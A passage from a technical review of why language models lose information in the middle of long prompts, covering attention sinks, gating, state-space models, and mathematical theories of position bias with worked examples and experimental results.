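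Gates don't always remove the first-token sink either. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, small models with only gates kept it. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that gating reduced the attention on the sink by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4 but mostly left it in the same place. When the researchers replaced a token in the text with the marker that normally ends a document, the strongest sink moved to the marker in 88% to 95% of tests without gates and 71% to 99% with them. This method could help test whether the sink at the start causes primacy. If it does, moving the sink into the middle of a prompt should change the accuracy curve.

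### Changing the training objective instead

A sink can also disappear without any change of architecture. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, by Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, introduces a set of measurements called SinkProbe. For the paper, they trained eight-layer transformers with about a million parameters on sequences of 96 tokens. Each sequence contained a key-value pair among filler symbols and three other pairs, and ended with that pair's key.

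One version of the model learned to predict the next token at every position as well as the answer, and its sink mass was 0.316. Another version, with the same architecture and data, learned to predict only the answer, and its sink mass was 0.049. Recall was similar, at 32.0% and 33.3% respectively. The sink therefore seems to come from having to predict at many positions where a head has little use for the earlier text, and it had little effect on retrieval in this test.

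Results from varying the randomness of the filler support the same explanation. The filler was a repeating pattern of 24 symbols, with some symbols replaced at random. Replacing more of them made the earlier text less useful for prediction, and sink mass rose from 0.095 with 15% replaced to 0.438 with half replaced. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Nearly equal recall is weaker evidence than it seems, because neither version was good at the task. A model that ignored the question and returned any of the four values in the sequence would score 25%. Sink mass also varied a lot between runs. Three runs of the version that predicted every token differed only in their random seeds, and their sink masses were 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405.

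Rizwan and colleagues conclude that sink mass and position bias varied independently. Their main evidence is a comparison of models with and without gates on sequences of 768 tokens, eight times the training length. The table shows percentage recall for answers in each quarter of the sequence.

| Model | Sink mass | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.126 | 20.6 | 22.3 | 28.2 | 35.8 |
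| Gate | 0.103 | 35.7 | 25.7 | 29.8 | 35.9 |

In these figures, the gated model has a U-shaped curve and the other shows only a recency effect. The paper's text describes the opposite, with the gated model's recall rising from about 22% in the first tenth to about 50% in the last, more steeply than the other model's. The text may refer to a separate test at fixed depths. The four quarters average 31.8%, the same as the model's overall score on 384 sequences, so each quarter probably includes about 96 sequences and has a margin of error of about 9 points. These differences are too uncertain to establish that sinks and position bias are independent, but they give no sign that less attention to the first token flattens the curve.

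The gates also did not work as intended. They stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.69 compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' best version, so the sink barely shrank. The version trained only on the answer would be a much better comparison because it had the same architecture and almost no sink, but the paper does not report its recall by position.

### Position effects without attention heads

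Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, found that Falcon Mamba 7B also loses the middle. It is a state-space model without attention heads, so a dip can occur without sinks or induction heads. They gave the model lists of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara", followed by the start of one of them, and the model had to supply the missing name. Accuracy was higher at both ends of the list than in the middle, and the dip was deeper when every statement used the same verb. Bajaj and colleagues had found, with a different test, that this model favours early tokens.

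The paper's introduction gives a version of the two-part explanation for transformers, linking primacy to attention sinks, and recency to diluted attention and failures of induction heads. It cites no experiment for the claim about induction heads. The paper's results show that a U-shaped curve can arise without either mechanism.

In a state-space model, each channel keeps a state and updates it at every token:

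new state = A × old state + B × input

The factor A, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of its past content that a channel keeps at each token. After 100 tokens, a channel with A = 0.9 keeps 0.003% of its content, while one with A = 0.999 keeps 90%. Fast decay explains the recency advantage, which weakened, as expected, when Airlangga and colleagues put random tokens between the list and the question.

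To explain primacy, the researchers searched for channels that keep most of their state until the end of the list. In the three layers with the most such channels, they set A to zero in those channels while the model processed the first statement. Recall of that statement fell sharply, while changing the same number of random channels had little effect, so recall of the first statement depends on these channels. But they made the change only during the first statement, so the test can't show whether the channels matter less for later ones. A channel with A = 0.999 keeps about 90% of an item after 100 tokens and 95% after 50, so slow decay alone should make the middle easier to remember than the start.

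In another, more helpful experiment, the team changed the starting state of layer 31. The state normally starts at zero, so the first items enter an empty memory. When the team instead filled it with random numbers between 0 and 1, accuracy rose mainly in the middle and the curve flattened. The special treatment of the start might come from this empty state, much as the first token in a transformer is special because it can attend only to itself. The team changed one layer at a time and presents this result for a single layer, so it may not be typical.

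In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, Morita (2025) trained models from scratch to avoid habits learned from natural text. Each model received 64, 128 or 256 random integers, then classified a series of test integers by whether they had been on the list. Every item was equally likely to come up at any point in the test. S4, an older type of state-space model, was most accurate on the first items and least accurate on the most recent ones, especially when they were tested immediately. This is primacy without recency, although the model's memory should in theory fade with time. Training had led to small update steps, which preserve old information but make neighbouring items harder to tell apart. Morita could not explain why accuracy was lower for recent items.

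A second type of recurrent network, an LSTM, had a flat curve on the same test. This differs from the strong primacy that Salvatore and colleagues found in their recurrent network, perhaps because of the task. In free recall, a model that starts with the first word has to hold the later words in memory while it outputs the earlier ones, whereas the questions in Morita's test came in random order. Transformers and Mamba answered everything correctly, so the test could not measure position effects in either.

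Results from these models make it risky to infer a sink or a failed induction head from the shape of an accuracy curve. They do not show what causes the dip in a transformer, which might have its own cause.

### Recent models, tested by position

Many newer models combine standard attention layers with linear attention layers, which drop softmax and, much like a state-space model, store the past in a state of fixed size. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) notes that the two usual ways of updating this state, letting old content decay and erasing parts of it, both favour recent information. Replacing standard attention layers with linear attention could therefore remove many sinks and still leave a position bias.

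In hybrid models, the softmax attention layers still seem to do the lookup. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the linear layers help build the query that the softmax layers use to retrieve the information. The copying step in the two-part explanation can therefore still fail in a hybrid, and a poor query from the linear layers could be another cause of failure.

Reports on new architectures rarely test how accuracy varies with the position of information in a long prompt. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compares a model that uses full attention in every layer with two hybrids that use it in one layer out of four. The better hybrid averaged 53.8 on nine benchmarks, against 49.9 for full attention. Those benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, languages and code, but don't measure accuracy by position.

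Tests of released models, by contrast, vary position but can't isolate the effect of the attention design. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) placed facts at different depths in long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted them almost perfectly at every depth. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell to about 80% at the exact midpoint. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy followed a clear U-shape, and on questions that needed inference it dropped to nearly 50% in the middle. These models differ in training data, size and much else, so the differences between their curves can't be attributed to sinks.

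Zhang and colleagues' maths problems produced some of the largest recent losses in the middle of prompts. They also tested prompts with a second copy of the target problem at the end. At 8,000 tokens, the second copy brought all nine models within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, it did the same for MiMo-v2-Flash and Kimi K2.5, but a Qwen model and GLM-4.7-FlashX stayed 10 and 12 points below. A copy near the question can make up for a failure in the middle whatever its cause, so this test does not distinguish between attention designs either.

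A more decisive test may come from Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. It uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and gated attention in the other 24. Rizwan and colleagues have published a plan to measure its sink mass and its recall by depth at seven lengths, from 4,000 to a million tokens, alongside an ordinary softmax model and one with gates but no linear attention layers. Under criteria set in advance, the sink counts as fixed if its mass stays below 0.05 at every length, and recall in the middle counts as fixed if it comes within 10 points of recall at the end. If recall in the middle is more than 25 points below recall at the end, it counts as not fixed, regardless of the sink mass.

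## Mathematical theories of position bias

State-space models can lose the middle of a prompt without any attention heads, but their memory works too differently to explain why transformers lose it. Several theorists have asked whether a transformer's own design favours the ends of a prompt. Without considering what the text means, they follow a pattern of attention weights through the layers to calculate each input token's influence, which is its total contribution to the last token's representation. The model predicts its answer from that representation.

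### Why early tokens have more routes to the output

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, the model has two attention layers, and every token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. Because of the causal mask, token 1 sees only itself, token 2 gives a weight of 1/2 to each of the first two tokens, and token 3 gives 1/3 to all three. Information from token 1 can reach token 3 in three ways:

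- It stays at token 1 in the first layer and moves to token 3 in the second, which contributes 1 × 1/3.
- It moves to token 2 and then to token 3, which contributes 1/2 × 1/3.
- It moves to token 3 in the first layer and stays there, which contributes 1/3 × 1/3.

The routes from token 1 add up to 0.61. Token 2 has two routes, totaling 0.28, and token 3 has one, with a weight of 0.11. Token 3 gives all three tokens the same attention in both layers, yet token 1 has more than five times as much influence as token 3.

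Primacy can arise without a sink because a sink is a high attention weight in a single head, while a token's influence depends on the combined weights in all the layers.

The number of routes grows quickly with distance and depth. In a model with 24 layers, 24 routes connect the last token to the one just before it, 300 connect it to the token two places back, and more than 92 million connect it to the token ten places back.

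### The drift towards the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, turned this counting into a general theory. (They are not the team that studied retrieval heads.) They treat the mask as a graph with an arrow from each token to every token that can attend to it, so that information takes one step along an arrow in each layer. Their model has only attention layers, with limits on the size of the learned matrices. Under those limits, no permitted attention weight can fall below some small number ε. After t + 1 layers, the influence of token j on any later token is then at most

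C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

for every token except the first, where C is a constant below 1. As layers are added, this bound shrinks to zero and the first token ends up with all the influence. The reason is that softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Every other token takes in a little of the first token's content at each layer, while the first token can never take in anything from the others.

The result also covers other masks. If each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, influence still drifts to the first token of the whole text, but more slowly. If the first few tokens form a prefix that every token can attend to, influence drifts to the prefix as a group. Gu and colleagues had found sinks in the same places, on the first token and on all the prefix tokens. Wu and colleagues conclude that sinks follow from the structure of the mask. The match is suggestive, but their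 theorem describes influence over many layers, not how much attention any one head gives the first token.

The theory predicts a stronger primacy effect in deeper models. Liu and colleagues found a clear primacy effect only in the two larger Llama-2 models, which are also deeper. This fits the prediction, but those models differ in more than depth. Real models also do not give the first token all the influence, so the theory must be incomplete.

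### Distance decay pulls the other way

Positional encodings that favour recent tokens work against this drift. With ALiBi, each layer multiplies a token's attention weight by about exp(−md), where d is its distance and m sets the strength of the decay. However a route divides the distance between layers, its steps add up to d, so every route from the same token shrinks by the same factor. Wu and colleagues show that, with t + 1 layers, influence is roughly proportional to

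(number of routes from d tokens back) × exp(−md)

The number of routes rises with distance while the decay factor falls, and their product peaks at a distance of d = t / (exp(m) − 1). In a model with 32 layers, the peak is about 295 tokens back if m is 0.1 and about 3,080 tokens back if m is 0.01. Stronger decay moves the peak towards the end of the prompt, and more layers move it towards the start.

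Under this formula, influence peaks at a single distance. In a prompt longer than that distance, the most influential tokens would lie inside the prompt rather than at its ends, which is the opposite of a U-shaped curve. Combining a mask that favours the start with an encoding that favours the end therefore does not necessarily produce a dip in the middle.

Rotary encoding has a similar but much weaker effect in this theory. The theory assumes that the model uses only the pairs of numbers that turn slowly, by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, so the decay matters only over long distances.

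### Small networks trained on a lookup task

Wu and colleagues also trained small networks made of attention layers and a classifier. Each input had eight items, each followed by a label, and ended with a query item. The network had to give the label of an earlier item from the same class as the query. The test used classes that were absent from training, so the network had to find the answer in the input.

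When the answer was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions during training, the networks were biased toward the start, and more layers made this bias stronger. ALiBi-style decay and rotary encoding both weakened it, decay more so. None of the networks showed a U-shaped position bias.

When the answer was always in the first or last position during training, two-layer networks with positional encoding did show a U-shaped pattern, performing better at both ends than in the middle, with or without a causal mask. With a mask but no positional encoding, they learned to favour only the start. Training on answers that were always first, always in the middle or always last did not produce a U-shaped pattern either.

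Attention sinks formed even in a two-layer network whose training data favoured no position, so a sink was not enough to produce a U-shaped position bias in this setting. The right training data could produce one even without the mask. The inputs were only 17 items and labels long, so these results are weak evidence about long prompts. They agree with the earlier recall experiments, in which the mix of training tasks determined whether GPT-2's recall dipped in the middle.

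### How residual connections add recency

The theory of Wu and colleagues leaves out residual connections. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, put them back. They describe each layer as a mixture:

new representation = (1 − λ) × old representation + λ × output of attention

The mixing weight λ is between 0 and 1. Information from the last token can now stay where it is through every layer, which gives that token an advantage.

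The table shows the effect in the three-token example, with λ = 0.5 wherever there is a residual connection. In the rows with decay, a token's attention weight halves with each step of distance, and the weights are then scaled to add up to one.

| Parts of the model | Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Mask and decay | 2 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
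| Mask and residual connection | 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| All three | 2 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| All three | 4 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The mask and the residual connection together produce a U-shaped position bias. Adding decay leaves only a recency effect, but doubling the number of layers then restores a shallow U. The three causes are complementary, and the shape of the bias depends on their balance.

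Herasimchyk and colleagues prove the direction of each effect for models of any depth. Each extra layer of masked attention moves influence towards the start of the prompt, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour recent tokens move it towards the end. They also explain why influence doesn't collapse onto the first token. Under the same limits on the matrices, it collapses only if the sum of the mixing weights λ grows without bound as layers are added. In most of the models they measured, λ fell with depth.

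According to the paper's abstract, these results prove a U-shaped bias. A later version, retitled *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, includes a counterexample, so the architecture makes a U-shaped bias possible but not inevitable. In the counterexample, the last of three tokens gives 98% of its attention to the middle one, which gives 99% of its own to itself. The theory's assumptions about attention still hold, but with enough mixing the middle token has 84% of the influence.

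### How well the theory fits trained models

To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues measured λ in five pretrained models that use ALiBi and calculated the influence of each position. They compared this with a direct measurement of how strongly a tiny change in each input token affects the probability of the predicted next token. Both curves were usually U-shaped.

For BLOOM-176B and MPT-7B, the two models in the main text, the rank correlations between prediction and measurement were 0.91 and 0.88. BLOOM-176B reached 0.98 on Wikipedia articles. Across all five models and three sets of texts, the correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.98, though later work quotes only 0.88 to 0.98. Every correlation was negative when the theory left out residual connections, so including them clearly improves it.

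The later version covers ten models, five of them with rotary encoding, and measures the difference between the curves as the distance influence would have to move along the prompt to turn one into the other. For prompts of only 256 tokens, the average distance was 9% of the prompt's length, compared with 62% without residual connections. On Wikipedia texts of 2,048 tokens, it was between 4% and 16%, depending on the model. The team points out that a small distance does not guarantee the same shape. For the rotary models, the calculation takes both λ and the attention pattern from the trained model, so it shows how learned attention accumulates rather than what the architecture does by itself.

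The same version reports an intervention, which is stronger evidence than a similar curve. The team multiplied the output of every attention layer in six models by 0.8 or 1.2, leaving the residual connections unchanged. Weaker attention should move influence from the start of the prompt to the end, and stronger attention should do the reverse. All 24 measured changes went in the predicted direction, but most were smaller than predicted, and four were too small to distinguish from zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, weakening attention raised the share of influence held by the last 26 tokens by 2.2 percentage points, compared with a prediction of 5.3. The balance between attention and the residual connection therefore affects influence in trained models, but the experiment did not measure recall.

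### A U before training

Because λ comes from trained models, these tests can't show whether the U exists before training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) addresses this by studying networks with random weights. Queries and keys in such a network are unrelated, so all scores are close to zero and attention is nearly even.

Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt, H the number of layers and α the mixing weight, which plays the same role as λ. For a long prompt, Chowdhury derives the density of influence at x, where an even spread would give a density of 1 everywhere:

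ρ(x) = sum over r from 1 to H of [H! / (r!(H − r)!)] × αʳ × (1 − α)ᴴ⁻ʳ × (ln(1/x))ʳ⁻¹ / (r − 1)!

Here r is the number of layers in which the information moves through attention instead of the residual connection. If it uses the residual connection in every layer, it stays at the last token, which adds a separate spike of (1 − α)ᴴ there.

With four layers and a mixing weight of 0.5, the formula becomes

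ρ(x) = (4 + 6L + 2L² + L³/6) / 16, where L = ln(1/x)

| Position in the prompt | Density of influence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.25 |

The spike on the last token is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625 of all the influence.

This density decreases throughout the prompt because L decreases, and so does every term that contains it. The same is true for any mixing weight between 0 and 1 and any depth of at least two layers. The low point is therefore just before the last token, and the middle ranks above every later position except the last token.

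On a plot of individual tokens, the curve still looks like a U, but its right arm is only one token wide. In a prompt of 2,048 tokens, the last token has about 500 times as much influence as the one before it. In the later version of their paper, Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that the same happens when attention is spread evenly. Influence falls from the first token to the second-last and rises only at the last.

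Lost-in-the-middle tests move whole passages, so the width of a peak in influence matters. If twenty passages of equal length fill the prompt, the four-layer formula gives the first 23% of the influence, the tenth 3.0%, and the twentieth 1.3%, excluding the spike at the last token. The spike would rarely help the twentieth passage, because the last token of a prompt usually belongs to the question or to a marker that starts the answer. Before training, influence would then be highest for early passages and lowest for the last. GPT-3.5-Turbo, by contrast, scored over 9 points higher with the answer in the twentieth passage than in the tenth.

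A recency effect that spans whole documents needs another cause, which could be a positional encoding that favours recent tokens or heads that learn to attend to nearby text. Chowdhury reports that in a pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, high influence extends over the last 10% to 15% of the tokens, about two or three passages out of twenty, and attributes this to training. The untrained architecture mainly explains the left arm of the U.

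The paper also describes the middle as a "dead zone" because, in the version without residual connections, its influence is of order 1/(H − 1)!, which is practically nothing in a deep model. With 24 layers and a mixing weight of about 0.11, which keeps the spike at 0.0625, the full formula gives a density of 0.43 at the midpoint, less than an even share but well above zero.

### The same curve with and without rotary encoding

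Chowdhury tested the theory on the 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B, using random weights and 2,048 tokens. The rank correlation between the formula's predictions and the measured influence was 0.99. Removing the rotary encoding hardly changed the curve, and the curves with and without it had a correlation of 0.99. Untrained GPT-2 models, which use a learned vector for each position, had a similar curve.

Rotary encoding makes no difference here because random queries and keys have no preferred direction. Rotating them by any angle leaves the distribution of their scores unchanged. Training gives them preferred directions, so rotation can then change that distribution. The experiment is good evidence that the curve before training does not come from rotary encoding, but rotary encoding could still affect a trained model.

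In the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, the highest influence was about 1,000 times the lowest, compared with about 100 times before training. So training did not remove the imbalance. But the larger ratio doesn't necessarily mean the middle lost influence, because training also added sharp local peaks. When Chowdhury joined 300-token extracts from different documents, the peaks appeared where one extract ended and the next began.

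### Whether sinks and induction heads are needed

An untrained network has no induction heads, and its attention is spread too evenly to form a sink. If some positions in the prompt already have more influence than others in such a network, neither mechanism is needed to produce that difference. This seriously challenges the two-part explanation, at least for the advantage of the start over the middle.

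The theory also gives no support to the idea that a sink deepens the dip. Suppose that, in the four-layer example, every token gives half of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly. Each step through attention then carries half as much content as before. A route with one such step loses half of its strength, while a route with four loses fifteen sixteenths. Early content depends more on routes with many steps, so it loses the most:

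| Position in the prompt | Density without a sink | Density with a sink |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Without the sink, content 1% of the way through the prompt has almost ten times as much influence as content at the midpoint. Adding the sink reduces this ratio to about five. In this simple model, the sink lowers the influence of all content and flattens the curve, which fits Barbero and colleagues' view that the sink limits mixing. A sink in a trained model could behave differently, because its strength varies between heads and tokens.

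The main objection to these theories is that they explain influence rather than accuracy. Influence is how much the output responds to a small change in a token, and a model can respond strongly to a passage without using the fact in it. An untrained network cannot answer a question no matter where the fact is in the prompt, so it has no accuracy curve to explain. Chowdhury acknowledges that the measure is not retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval for future work. Their measurements on trained models use ordinary web pages and articles, where the next word often depends on the last few, so some of the measured recency bias may come from the text rather than the architecture.

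A learned head can easily outweigh the baseline. If the last token attends evenly to 2,048 tokens, each gets a weight of about 0.0005. A copying head might give the right token a weight of 0.9, about 1,800 times as much. One such head in one layer could be enough to retrieve a fact from the middle. The GPT-2 models trained only on free recall remembered nearly every word in the list, although they had a causal mask and residual connections.

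Training could also amplify the baseline. Chowdhury argues that a token with little influence on the output also produces a weak training signal, so a model learns to use the middle more slowly than the ends. In a run of 100 training steps on 50 documents, the influence of middle tokens fell further behind that of the last token, but the run was far too short to show what happens over full training.

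Rotary position encoding gives only the distances between tokens, yet models that use it also have information about where each token is in the text. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces this information to the causal mask and to the first token's representation, which later layers read through heads that attend to the sink. The position signal that Yu and colleagues altered also comes mainly from the mask. If heads learn to use absolute position, the sink could contribute to position bias by helping them distinguish the start of a prompt from the rest, without taking any attention from content.

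The argument about weak training signals can be tested. If it is right, a model trained on a lookup task with answers spread evenly across positions should improve first at the start of the prompt and later in the middle. The gap might close by the end of training, so researchers would need to measure accuracy by position at many checkpoints. If accuracy rose at the same rate everywhere, the uneven influence present at the start of training would be an unlikely cause of the dip.
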